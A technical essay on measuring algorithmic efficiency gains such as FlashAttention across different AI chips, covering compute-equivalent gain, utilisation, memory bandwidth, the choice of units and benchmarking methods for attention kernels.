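# Measuring algorithmic efficiency gains across different AI chips

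## What compute-equivalent gain means, and how a chip's memory works

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency is how much computing a method needs to reach a given result. Engineers improve it by changing the design of a model, the data it learns from, or the programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip. They usually measure the improvement on one kind of chip, which raises the question of how much time the same technique would save on another.

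FlashAttention is a program that speeds up attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each token (a word or part of a word) to the others in a text. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on eight NVIDIA A100 chips. Training took 2.7 days with FlashAttention and 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software, and both models predicted text equally well. That is a gain by a factor of 1.7 over Megatron-LM, and of 3.5 over the slower Hugging Face software, which took 9.5 days. These figures don't necessarily apply to other chips, because FlashAttention's speed comes from the mismatch between the A100's fast arithmetic and its slow memory, which differs from chip to chip.

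The question matters a good deal for export-controlled chips: chips whose sale to some countries needs a government licence, or chips that a maker has redesigned to fall below the licensing limits. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on NVIDIA's H800 while export controls restricted its access to high-end chips, as Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

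### Compute-equivalent gain

Forecasters like to express improvements in AI as the extra computing that would have produced the same result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named this quantity the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They were studying techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, and they wanted a common measure because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a knowledge quiz are hard to compare. To calculate the CEG, they take a model trained with compute C and measure how well it does with the technique added. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique. The CEG is C′/C.

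Both quantities in that ratio belong to the same level of performance, so the formula can also take the shape that Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) use in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}} \quad \text{at equal performance}$$

Suppose an old method needs 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and a new method needs 2 × 10²². The new method's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is the first number divided by the second, which is 3.

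The phrase "equal performance" doesn't specify which model's performance to match. Davidson and colleagues use the improved model's performance and calculate how much more compute the old method would need to reach it. They acknowledge that one could equally use the old model's performance and calculate how much compute the new method would save. The two results agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. In the example, an old-style model trained with 2 × 10²² operations is weaker than the improved model, and the new method might match it with 10²² operations, for a CEG of 2.

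The ratio is also unreliable when extra training compute barely raises a benchmark score, because any technique that does raise the score will look equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues found this with Minerva, a Google model tuned for mathematics. Their fitted curve gave a CEG of 1,200,000 on one benchmark for fine-tuning combined with majority voting, and they call some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high.

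FlashAttention saves time without changing the model's mathematics. Whether that counts as a gain depends on how compute is defined. Sanderson and colleagues count operations, so they give FlashAttention a formal CEG of 1, despite a speed-up of two to four times.

### Operations, speed and utilisation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and is a unit of work. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which chip makers quote in trillions (TFLOP/s). The time a training run takes is the total FLOP it needs divided by the FLOP/s the chips actually achieve.

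A chip's achieved rate is always below its advertised one. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) gives the A100's peak as 312 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication at 16-bit precision, but only 19.5 TFLOP/s for other arithmetic at 32-bit, so an operation outside a matrix multiplication takes sixteen times as long. Well-optimised matrix multiplication reaches 80–90% of peak. The original FlashAttention reached 25–40%, and FlashAttention-2 reached 50–73%.

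Utilisation is this share of peak, with only useful operations in the numerator. For a whole training run, *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{FLOP per token}}{\text{peak FLOP/s at the precision used}}$$

Researchers can calculate the FLOP per token from the model's design, without a counter on the chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows a convention from Google's PaLM model, which counts six operations per parameter plus a term for attention that grows with the length of the text. A model with one billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token, excluding attention. If an A100 processes 20,000 tokens a second, it does 120 TFLOP/s of useful work, and utilisation is 38%.

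A utilisation percentage means little on its own. Dao reached 225 TFLOP/s per A100 when training GPT-style models, which is 72% utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pretraining on NVIDIA's B300, or about 470 TFLOP/s out of a peak of 2,250. Each B300 therefore did about twice as much useful work per second as each of Dao's A100s, at less than a third of the utilisation. The models differ, and so do the counting methods. The Beam figure leaves out the core attention operations (about 2% of the total) and drops to 18% when the warm-up after restarts is included.

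### Where a chip keeps its data

Low utilisation often means that the arithmetic units are waiting for data. An accelerator has several levels of storage, and the fast ones are small. Dao and colleagues give these figures for the A100. Its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the large store outside the chip, holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processors also has 192 KB of on-chip memory (SRAM) next to its arithmetic units. Together, these memories hold only about 20 MB, but they deliver around 19 TB per second, about ten times as much as HBM.

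ICLR Blogposts' *The Evolution of FlashAttention* reports that fetching data takes roughly 20 clock cycles from on-chip memory (SRAM) and about 500 from HBM. Between the two is a cache of 40 to 50 MB, but the hardware decides what goes into it, so programmers mostly plan around HBM and SRAM.

Whether slow memory slows a program down depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the amount of arithmetic it does per byte fetched, measured in FLOP per byte. Multiplying two large matrices has a high intensity because each number is used in many multiplications, while adding two lists of numbers has a low one. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the break-even intensity. For the A100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, ICLR Blogposts put it at 12.5 FLOP per byte (19.5 TFLOP/s over 1.555 TB/s). For the matrix units, it is about 200. A program below the break-even intensity is memory-bound,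 so faster arithmetic units would not speed it up, and a program above it is compute-bound.

### Standard attention

For a text of N tokens, attention starts from three matrices: the queries Q, the keys K and the values V. Each has N rows, one per token, and d columns. A model runs several copies of the operation side by side, called heads; in GPT-2, N is 1,024 and d is 64. The standard method uses a separate kernel (a program that carries out one operation on the chip) for each of three steps:

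1. Scores. Load Q and K, compute S = QKᵀ, and write S to HBM. S has N rows and N columns, and each entry scores how relevant one token is to another.
2. Softmax. Read S back, turn each row into positive weights that add up to 1, and write the weights P to HBM.
3. Weighted sum. Read P and V, compute O = PV, and write O to HBM. Each row of O is a weighted average of the rows of V.

Q, K, V and O each have 65,536 numbers per head, while S and P each have over a million and grow with the square of the text's length. At two bytes a number, S takes 2 MB, ten times what one processor can hold on-chip, so the chip has to write it to HBM and read it back.

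The softmax step does perhaps five operations per score and moves four bytes, two in and two out, which is barely over one FLOP per byte against a break-even of 12.5. ICLR Blogposts classifies the two matrix products as compute-bound, but that looks doubtful with heads this narrow. Each score takes 128 operations (64 multiplications and 64 additions) and requires writing two bytes, so the intensity cannot exceed 64 FLOPs per byte, well short of the break-even of 200 for matrix products. On this rough count, all three steps are memory-bound.

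Dao and colleagues measured memory traffic and running time with 16 heads and 64 texts at a time. At that size, S alone takes up about 2.1 GB, and the three steps move that much data four times before the backward pass, the half of a training step that computes how to adjust the parameters. For both passes together, they recorded 40.3 GB of HBM traffic and a running time of 41.7 milliseconds. Moving 40.3 GB at the A100's bandwidth takes 20 to 27 milliseconds, so roughly half to two thirds of the running time is spent moving data.

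### How FlashAttention avoids the traffic

FlashAttention produces the same output, without approximation, and never writes S or P to HBM. It processes the matrices in blocks small enough for on-chip memory. Softmax makes this difficult because it seems to need an entire row of scores before it can start. A token's weight is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials in the whole row. Programs also first subtract the row's largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and finding it requires the entire row too.

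Milakov and Gimelshein (2018), in *Online normalizer calculation for softmax*, had already found the way round. A program can keep a running maximum m and a running sum of exponentials ℓ, and correct the sum whenever a larger score turns up. For two blocks with maxima m₁ and m₂ and sums ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the merged values are

$$m = \max(m_1, m_2), \qquad \ell = e^{m_1 - m}\,\ell_1 + e^{m_2 - m}\,\ell_2$$

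They used the trick on softmax alone, where it cut memory accesses by a quarter and made softmax up to 1.3 times as fast on NVIDIA's V100. Dao and colleagues extended it to all of attention by correcting the partial output with the same factors.

For example, a row might have four scores, 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 0, whose exponentials are 1, 2, 4 and 1. The corresponding values are the plain numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The first block takes two of the scores and the second takes the other two.

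| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 0.693 | 1.386, 0 | |
| Maximum m | 0.693 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Exponentials after subtracting m | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.25 | |
| Sum ℓ | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.25 = 2 |
| Exponentials times values | 25 | 40 | 0.5 × 25 + 40 = 52.5 |
| Output | | | 52.5 / 2 = 26.25 |

The factor of 0.5 is e^(0.693 − 1.386), which corrects block 1 for the new, higher maximum. Computing the whole row at once gives weights of 1/8, 2/8, 4/8 and 1/8, and the same weighted average of the values, 26.25. When the program reaches block 2, it needs only the maximum and sum of block 1's scores and the partial output, not the scores themselves.

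The full forward pass repeats this merge in a double loop. The kernel loads one block of K and V into on-chip memory, then goes through the blocks of Q. For each block of Q, it loads the running output, maximum and sum, computes a small block of scores, merges the result and writes the three running quantities back. After the last block of Q, it loads the next block of K and V. In Dao's 2023 revision, the kernel divides by ℓ only at the end, which avoids some of the operations that take sixteen times as long as those in a matrix multiplication.

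Training needs one more idea. The backward pass uses the weights P again, and the standard method keeps all N × N of them in HBM for that purpose. FlashAttention keeps only the output and the two numbers m and ℓ for each row, and in the backward pass it computes the blocks of S and P afresh from Q and K. This recomputation adds arithmetic. Dao and colleagues report 13% more operations than standard attention on the benchmark above. (Their absolute counts look far too low: six matrix products of that size come to about 820 billion operations, where they list 66.6 billion for the standard method. The ratio is more believable, since recomputation means seven matrix products in place of six.)

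In return, HBM traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and the running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The computation ran 5.7 times as fast despite using more operations, so counting operations misses the gain altogether. Traffic fell by a larger factor than running time because once data arrives quickly enough, something else limits the speed. Dao and colleagues observed this in the forward pass by varying the block size. Larger blocks meant fewer trips to HBM and shorter running times, up to a size of about 256. Beyond that, other factors such as arithmetic limited the speed, and still larger blocks would not have fitted in the A100's on-chip memory anyway. That size limit depends on the chip, as does the number of trips to HBM.

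## Choosing the unit: operations, time or money

FlashAttention's speed-up on the A100 came with extra arithmetic, so the same change is a large gain in time and a small loss in operations. Sanderson and colleagues met this problem when they measured whole training runs. They estimate a run's compute as

$$C \propto \text{active parameters per step} \times \text{training steps}$$

where the active parameters are the ones the model uses on a given token. FlashAttention changes neither number, which is why its CEG is formally 1.

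They also tested it by training models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps, with and without FlashAttention, in nanoGPT, a small public program for training GPT-2-style models. Measured in steps, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was 1.063 for the smaller model and 1.000 for the larger. FlashAttention cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model, a time-based gain of 1.28, and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger, a gain of 1.51.

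The 1.063 is almost certainly noise, since FlashAttention computes the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding. It gives a rough idea of the method's error, so a measured gain of 6% in an experiment like this may not be real.

### How the units are linked

With F for operations, P for the chip's peak speed and u for utilisation, a computation takes a time T = F / (P × u). If the old and new methods run on the same chip at the same precision, P cancels:

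$$\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} \times \frac{u_{\text{new}}}{u_{\text{old}}}$$

The time-based gain is therefore the operation-based gain multiplied by the rise in utilisation. Dao and colleagues' A100 benchmark gives two of these three quantities.

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (GFLOP) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 0.89 |
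| HBM traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
| Running time (ms) | 41.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

The operation-based gain is 0.89 and the time-based gain is 5.7, so utilisation must have risen by a factor of about 6.4. Only the ratios are usable, because the listed operation counts are far too low to give a meaningful utilisation figure.

F and u have to count the same operations. The table's counts include the scores that FlashAttention recomputes in the backward pass. Utilisation figures for a whole training run normally exclude such repeats because they aren't useful work. On that convention, the two methods do equal amounts of arithmetic, so the operation-based gain is 1 and utilisation rises by a factor of 5.7. Engineers call utilisation with repeats hardware FLOPs utilisation and utilisation without them model FLOPs utilisation; *The Framework Tax* (2023) mentions both. Either works in the identity,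 but combining the table's operation-based gain with model FLOPs utilisation (0.89 × 5.7) gives an incorrect time-based gain of 5.1.

The same reasoning works with bytes in place of operations. Standard attention moves 9.2 times as much data as FlashAttention, but it moves the data faster, at 0.97 TB per second compared with 0.60. Multiplying 9.2 by 0.60/0.97 again gives a speedup of 5.7.

### A slip in the first version of the paper

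In March 2025, Sanderson's team published an earlier version of the study, *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which gave a different result. They trained a small GPT-2 on NVIDIA's H100 and reported a CEG of 0.71 to 0.81 for FlashAttention, which would mean it wasted compute. Elsewhere in the paper, they used FlashAttention's speed-up of two to four times as its CEG.

The low figure comes from a mistake in their formula, which multiplies the number of steps by the average utilisation. Utilisation is a rate, so it has to be multiplied by time to give an amount of work. They instead attribute the low figure to FlashAttention's higher utilisation (15.0% against 11.3%), which made the run appear to use more operations. The baseline ran for 330 minutes at 11.3%, and the FlashAttention run for 250 minutes at 15.0%. Multiplying time by utilisation gives 3,729 and 3,755, which agree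 to within 1%. Both runs therefore did the same useful arithmetic, and the 1.33-fold rise in utilisation accounts for the 1.32-fold speedup.

The mistake also affects the paper's other results, and multiplying each CEG by the ratio of the new utilisation to the old corrects it. Two of the techniques change the model itself. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between layers, and rotary embedding encodes a token's position by rotating the vectors that represent it. Both let the model reach the baseline's loss in fewer steps. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's utilisations and training times, for the loss that the baseline reached at 50,000 steps.

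| Technique | Published CEG | Operation-based gain | Time-based gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 2.24 | 2.18 | 2.11 |
| Rotary embedding | 1.54 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| FlashAttention | 0.81 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| All three | 3.03 | 3.46 | 3.94 |

Rotary embedding cut the number of steps by a factor of 1.43, but each step took 8% longer, so the saving in time was smaller. The published formula counted this slowdown as a further gain. FlashAttention's 1.08 is the same sort of noise as the 1.063 above, and it inflates the time-based figure; over the full 50,000 steps the gain was 1.32. The corrected value for all three techniques together is 3.46, which is probably the source of the 3.5 in the paper's abstract and in Josephson's account of the work.

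(The utilisations themselves are about half what they should be. Foley and colleagues divided by a peak of 1,979 TFLOP/s, which the H100 reaches only on matrices where half the entries are zero. The error cancels in the ratios.)

The March paper also estimates CEGs from other people's publications, and there the units vary from one row to the next.

| Technique | CEG | What the estimate compares |
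|---|---|---|
| Transformer (the design behind current language models) | 10–50 | Operations used in training |
| Rotary embedding | 1.7 | Parameters, for equal steps |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67 | Speed of convergence |
| Sparse attention (each token attends to only some others) | 4.84 | Parameters, multiplied by time per step |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the model runs on each token) | 7–11 | Training speed at the low end; chip-hours of two models on different chips at the high end |
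| Multi-query attention (all heads share keys and values) | 1 in training, up to 12.1 in use | Time per token |
| FlashAttention | 2–4 | Speed of attention |

Foley and colleagues counted one saving twice in their sparse attention figure. The sparse model had half as many parameters as the comparison model and took 0.55 units of time per step instead of 1.33. They multiplied these two ratios, although the smaller size is one reason the steps were shorter. The gain is 2.4 times when measured by time per step alone.

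Even when time is the only unit, the gain from multi-query attention differs between training and generating text. It reduced training time from 13.2 to 13.0 microseconds per token. In the decoder, the part of the model that generates text, it reduced the time per token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, because the decoder must reread the stored keys and values for every new token and multi-query attention makes them smaller.

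These differences are large compared with the gains that forecasters care about. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AI companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. One team's values for FlashAttention range from 0.71 to 4, mostly because of the choice of unit.

### Compute-independent does not mean chip-independent

Foley and colleagues sort techniques by comparing each one with its predecessor at low and high levels of compute. A compute-independent technique brings a similar gain at both. A compute-dependent one does little or even harms the model at low compute, but brings a large gain at high compute. The transformer is their main example of a compute-dependent technique, while layer normalisation, rotary embedding and FlashAttention are compute-independent.

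They put FlashAttention in that class because it saved time and memory at every text length its developers tested, doesn't make the model worse, and is now used in almost all transformer models. They also concede that it depends heavily on the design of GPUs (the graphics processors that most developers use for AI), because it takes advantage of on-chip memory being faster than high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

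The two statements are compatible, because "compute" in "compute-independent" means the amount of computing. The test varies the size of the run but not the chip. A technique could bring the same gain in a one-hour run and a one-month run on A100s, but no gain on a chip with a different memory. A compute-independent gain may therefore not survive a change of hardware, for instance to an export-controlled chip.

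Even the narrower claim depends on the unit. Measured in operations, FlashAttention's gain is about 1 at every size, so it is independent of scale only in the sense that there is no gain at any scale. Measured in time, the gains were 1.28 and 1.51 for the two nanoGPT models. Two small models are too few to establish a trend, but such a trend would fit Josephson's definition of the class, which allows benefits to "continue or accelerate" with scale, better than the paper's own wording of similar gains at both levels.

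Foley and colleagues leave out of their analysis a group of techniques they call compute-unlocking, such as low-precision arithmetic and the software that spreads training over many chips. These techniques mainly help developers use compute more effectively and train larger models, and generally bring no CEG. FlashAttention arguably belongs in this group, because it raises utilisation and also makes it practical to use texts about four times as long.

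Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the CEG as a ratio of FLOP, so a faster kernel for the same mathematics does not count as an improvement. The paper also asks whether algorithms would have seemed to improve more slowly without the build-up of data centres.

### The efficiency misnomer

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Google, had described the general problem some years earlier. It compared parameter counts, operation counts and speed, and found that they can rank the same models differently. The misnomer is calling a model efficient because it does well on one of these measures.

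Parameter counts are the least reliable measure. The Universal Transformer uses the same parameters in every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as a model with many. The Switch Transformer, a mixture of experts, has an enormous number of parameters but uses only a small fraction of them on each token. Which of the two looks better depends on the measure chosen.

Operation counts are misleading when the chip can't do the operations efficiently. Dehghani and colleagues compared image models on Google's TPU v3 chips, including a deep, narrow model with 48 layers and a wide model with similar numbers of parameters and operations. The deep model was clearly more efficient by those two measures. The wide model was not necessarily worse in speed, because the chip has to run layers one after another but can do much of the work within a layer in parallel.

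A more extreme case is weight decomposition, which replaces one large matrix with several smaller ones. Dehghani and colleagues cite work in which it removed 75% of a network's operations, and other work in which it ran slower on GPUs, whose software handles one large multiplication better than several small ones. If both happened in the same network, it would perform fewer operations but take longer, the reverse of FlashAttention. The operation-based gain would be 4 and the time-based gain below 1, so utilisation would have fallen by more than a factor of four.

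Even for closely related models the measures drift apart. Dehghani and colleagues list operations and running times for one image model that cuts pictures into patches of various sizes. Going from patches 8 pixels wide to 16 reduced operations by a factor of 4.5 and time by 5.5. Going from 32 to 64 reduced operations by 4.8 and time by only 3.5. (These aren't efficiency gains in the sense used here, as nothing holds accuracy equal.)

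*The Framework Tax* likewise warns that operation counts often fail to predict real efficiency. It suggests that delay in the software framework, the layer of programs between the model's code and the chip, may be a cause alongside slow arithmetic and slow memory. All these causes lower the utilisation ratio, but the ratio doesn't show where the time was lost.

Speed depends on the chip, the software and even the programmer's skill, so a difference in speed between two methods may come from how they were implemented. Dehghani and colleagues recommend keeping the hardware fixed, reporting every available measure, and limiting the claim to the exact set-up tested.

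They also distrust step counts, because one optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) can do more work per step than another. And a method that reaches one level of quality sooner may fall behind at a higher one. This matters for the March results for layer normalisation and rotary embedding, because Foley and colleagues stopped at 50,000 steps and the full-size nanoGPT model needs about 600,000 to converge. It shouldn't affect the result for FlashAttention, which has the same loss curve as the baseline.

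### What carries over to another chip

The identity separates the part of a gain that belongs to the method from the part that belongs to the chip. If the target chip does the same arithmetic at the same precision, the operation-based gain stays the same. It therefore cancels out of the transfer ratio, which is the time-based gain on the target chip divided by the one on the source chip:

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{(u_{\text{new}}/u_{\text{old}})_{\text{target}}}{(u_{\text{new}}/u_{\text{old}})_{\text{source}}}$$

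Both methods' utilisation has to be determined again on the target chip, because the gain depends on the old method's as much as the new one's. On a hypothetical chip with the A100's arithmetic units and much faster memory, standard attention might reach twice its A100 utilisation while FlashAttention's stayed the same. FlashAttention's utilisation would then be 3.2 times standard attention's instead of 6.4 times, the time-based gain would be about 2.9 instead of 5.7, and the transfer ratio would be 0.5. FlashAttention would run as fast as it does on the A100, but its gain would be smaller because standard attention would run faster.

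Two chips can execute different numbers of operations for the same method. Dehghani and colleagues note that the TPU v3 pads its inputs to a multiple of 128 tokens, which can add up to 50% to memory use. An image model with 197 tokens, for example, would occupy space for 256. The padding probably adds some arithmetic too, although the difference in operations between chips will usually be small compared with the change in utilisation.

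A change of precision matters more. If the new method also moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, P no longer cancels, and the time-based gain is multiplied by the ratio of the chip's 8-bit peak to its 16-bit peak. This doubles the gain on a chip whose 8-bit peak is twice as high, but has no effect on a chip without fast 8-bit units. Foley and colleagues name lower precision as one reason successive versions of FlashAttention are hard to compare.

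The new kernel also has to exist for the target chip. Dao and colleagues wrote theirs in CUDA, NVIDIA's low-level programming system, and warn that such implementations may not transfer between GPU designs. Counting operations would give the same gain of 0.89 even for a chip that cannot run the kernel.

### Money and energy

A developer with a fixed budget cares about cost. The cost-based gain is the cost of reaching a result with the old method divided by the cost with the new one. For rented chips, cost is the price per chip-hour times the hours. If both methods run on the same chip, the price cancels and the cost-based gain equals the time-based gain. At an assumed $2 an hour, the March training run would fall from $11.00 to $8.34 with FlashAttention, a gain of 1.32 in either unit.

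The time-based and cost-based gains diverge when the chip changes. Suppose a slower chip rents for $1 an hour and takes twice as long, 500 minutes. The run again costs $8.34, so the cost-based gain over the original baseline is still 1.32, but the time-based gain is 0.66, which is a loss. Which figure matters depends on whether the developer is short of money or time. If the faster chip is unavailable, the developer may have to accept the longer run.

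Energy has to be measured separately. It is average power times time, so the energy gain is the time gain multiplied by the ratio of old power to new power. A chip that is busier with arithmetic usually draws more power, which would make the energy gain smaller than the time gain, but FlashAttention also avoids a lot of memory traffic, which uses energy too. If power rose from 400 to 500 watts, a time gain of 1.32 would mean an energy gain of only about 1.06.

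Prices can also be used to measure progress across the whole field. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, who took the fall in the price of using open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remainder, about a factor of 3 a year, to algorithms. The essay compares this with an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, and a guess by Amodei of about a factor of 4 a year. The three correspond to halving times of 7½, 8 and 6 months, which agree closely, but their units differ. Dividing out hardware prices leaves gains in utilisation in the result, so the price-based estimate includes the gain from a faster kernel, whereas a count of training operations does not.

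Each unit suits a different question. Researchers can use operations to see whether a method needs less arithmetic, regardless of the chip. Engineers can use time to estimate how long a run will take on the chip they have, and buyers can use cost to work out what a budget will achieve. Forecasters usually want to multiply an amount of computing by an efficiency gain, and must avoid counting the same improvement twice. For example, suppose a forecaster estimates the operations in a training run from the number of chips, the hours and a utilisation of 40% measured with FlashAttention. The 40% already includes the speed-up from FlashAttention, so multiplying by a further two to four would count it twice.

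## Measuring the gain on one chip, from the kernel to the training run

How an engineer measures the two running times behind a time-based gain can change the result as much as the technique does. Papers on attention kernels from 2026 describe their tests in enough detail to show this. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a variant of FlashAttention-4, the version of FlashAttention for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The variant mostly subtracts a fixed number from each row of scores instead of a running maximum, so it rarely has to correct its partial outputs. On a B200, a Blackwell data-centre chip, with a 1,000-watt power limit, it was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average over 24 cases, a time-based gain of 1.073.

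The cases cover six text lengths, the forward and backward passes, and attention with and without a causal mask. The mask hides later tokens from each token, which is necessary when training a language model to predict the next one. Each case uses 16-bit numbers, 16 heads of width 128 and 32,768 tokens in total. The gains below come from the paper's throughput figures.

| Text length | Forward, no mask | Forward, causal | Backward, no mask | Backward, causal |
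|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.4% | −3.8% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| 2,048 | 13.1% | −2.3% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
| 4,096 | 12.8% | −1.1% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| 8,192 | 12.9% | 0.4% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 16,384 | 13.1% | −0.9% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| 32,768 | 12.9% | −1.4% | 6.2% | −2.8% |

The causal forward pass is 1.5% slower on average. Stashuk and colleagues explain that the weighted sum still has to wait for the softmax weights, and masking leaves less other arithmetic to do during the wait. Only the causal columns matter for training a language model, and their average gain is 3.1%, less than half the headline figure.

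### Choosing the baseline, shapes and precision

The choice of baseline probably affects the measured gain most. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) presents attention kernels from Yandex that use 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. On a B200, the 8-bit kernel took 0.89 milliseconds for the forward and backward passes over four texts of 4,096 tokens. The researchers ran the same job with several other programs.

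| Baseline | Precision | Time (ms) | Gain of the new kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of kernels | 8-bit | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| FlashAttention-4 | 16-bit | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| cuDNN | 16-bit | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| PyTorch's built-in attention | 16-bit | 6.30 | 7.1 |

All four gains are correct, but the gain of 7.1 mostly reflects how badly PyTorch's built-in attention handled texts packed together in this way. The fairest baseline is the fastest program a developer could otherwise have used on the same chip. Comparing 8-bit with 16-bit attention also mixes the gain from a better kernel with the gain from lower precision. Isolating the kernel's own contribution requires a baseline at the same precision, which here gives a gain of 1.18.

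The gain also depends on tensor shapes, meaning the number of texts, their lengths, and the number and width of the heads. It was 1.10 over the fastest baseline with 16 texts of 4,096 tokens, and 1.40 with one text of 8,192 tokens and 224 texts of 256 tokens. The second gain was larger partly because the new kernel is better at sharing uneven work among the chip's processors.

Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, tested a 4-bit kernel for the forward pass on NVIDIA's GB200, another Blackwell product. Its gain over a 16-bit kernel was 1.17 at 256 tokens, 1.34 at 1,024 and 1.78 at 4,096, and reached 2.13 at 8,192 tokens with 64 heads. Because the gain varies with shape, the figure to use for a given model is the one measured at the shapes closest to that model's.

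### Timing the two passes

The forward and backward passes need separate timings, since a technique can speed up one and slow down the other. The overall gain should then be calculated by comparing total times rather than averaging the two gains. At 8,192 tokens with the causal mask, the published throughputs imply that FlashAttention-4 takes 0.80 ms forward and 2.37 ms backward, while Stashuk and colleagues' kernel takes 0.79 and 2.18 ms. The total falls from 3.16 to 2.97 ms, a gain of 6.5%. Averaging the two gains would give about 4.5%, which is too low because the backward pass takes three quarters of the time.

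The first few runs of a kernel are usually slow, because the software may still be compiling code and the chip's clock and temperature haven't settled. Hu runs each kernel for 300 milliseconds before recording anything and then takes the median over three seconds. The order of the tests also matters, because one kernel can leave the chip warmer for the next. Velikonivtsev and colleagues reverse the order in every other round. Stashuk and colleagues run three programs in all six possible orders, and two of the programs are identical copies of FlashAttention-4. Any difference between the two copies is noise, so a gain no larger than that difference could also be noise.

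Another source of error is launch overhead, the time the host computer takes to start a kernel on the chip. If a new kernel cuts the run time from 0.16 ms to 0.09 ms, the gain is 1.78, but adding 0.01 ms of launch time to both measurements would lower it to 1.7. Velikonivtsev and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by recording each call as a CUDA graph, a stored sequence of operations that the chip can replay with little help from the host.

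Stashuk and colleagues prepare the launches of their own kernel in advance but start FlashAttention-4 in its ordinary way, and they acknowledge that this difference affects the timings. The shortest forward cases take about 0.2 ms, so each microsecond of difference in launch cost could change the result by half a percentage point. That is small next to a gain of 13%, but it could matter for the causal cases.

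The engineer also has to decide where the timed region begins and ends. An 8-bit kernel needs a scale for each group of numbers to convert them from 16-bit, and the timing can include or exclude the computation of those scales. Over 30 sets of shapes, Velikonivtsev and colleagues' median gain over 8-bit cuDNN was 7.4% if cuDNN received all its scales in advance, 10.3% if it computed the scales of its inputs during the test, and 112% if it computed all of them, which requires a second forward and backward pass. They use the second method for their main results because each real training step has new inputs. Hu leaves the conversion to 4-bit out of the kernel's time, so 2.13 is an upper limit on the gain a user of that kernel would see.

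### Recording clock speed, power and software

A chip lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power limit, so the same kernel can run at different speeds on the same model of chip. Stashuk and colleagues also report an earlier test at 750 watts, where their kernel gained 13.4% in the forward pass and 24.4% in the backward pass over another version of FlashAttention-4. At 1,000 watts, the gains without a mask were 13.0% in the forward pass and 10.4% in the backward pass.

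The 750-watt test also used 48 heads instead of 16, other batch sizes and a different baseline, so the difference can't be attributed to power. (The backward gain was 32% over the public FlashAttention-4, which was run on a separate B200, and 36% over cuDNN.) The clock speed is also uncertain, because the launch records contain a request to fix it at 1,965 MHz, while the final report describes the clocks as unlocked. Measuring the effect of the power limit would require repeating one test with only that setting changed.

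Changing the software version can affect speed more than changing the kernel. Velikonivtsev and colleagues found that the same source code ran 18.6% to 20.6% faster or slower under a different version of CuTe DSL, the programming system that compiled it, although the output was bit-identical. That difference is about as large as the biggest gain in the first table above (19.4%) and larger than all the others. Stashuk and colleagues list the version of each tool and the exact revision of FlashAttention-4 they used. Their copy peaked at 1,582.5 TFLOP/s, 1.9% below the published 1,613. The cause of the gap is uncertain because the original publication doesn't specify its revision.

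### Counting the operations

When the TFLOP/s figures for the old and new kernels use the same operation count, the count cancels out of their ratio. The count matters when someone compares TFLOP/s from two papers or calculates utilisation.

For B texts of N tokens and H heads of width d, Stashuk and colleagues count 4BHN²d operations in an unmasked forward pass and 10BHN²d in the backward pass. The backward count covers five matrix products, including the one that recomputes the scores. Excluding that product would lower the count to 8BHN²d and every backward throughput by a fifth. With a causal mask, they halve both counts because the mask removes about half of the scores.

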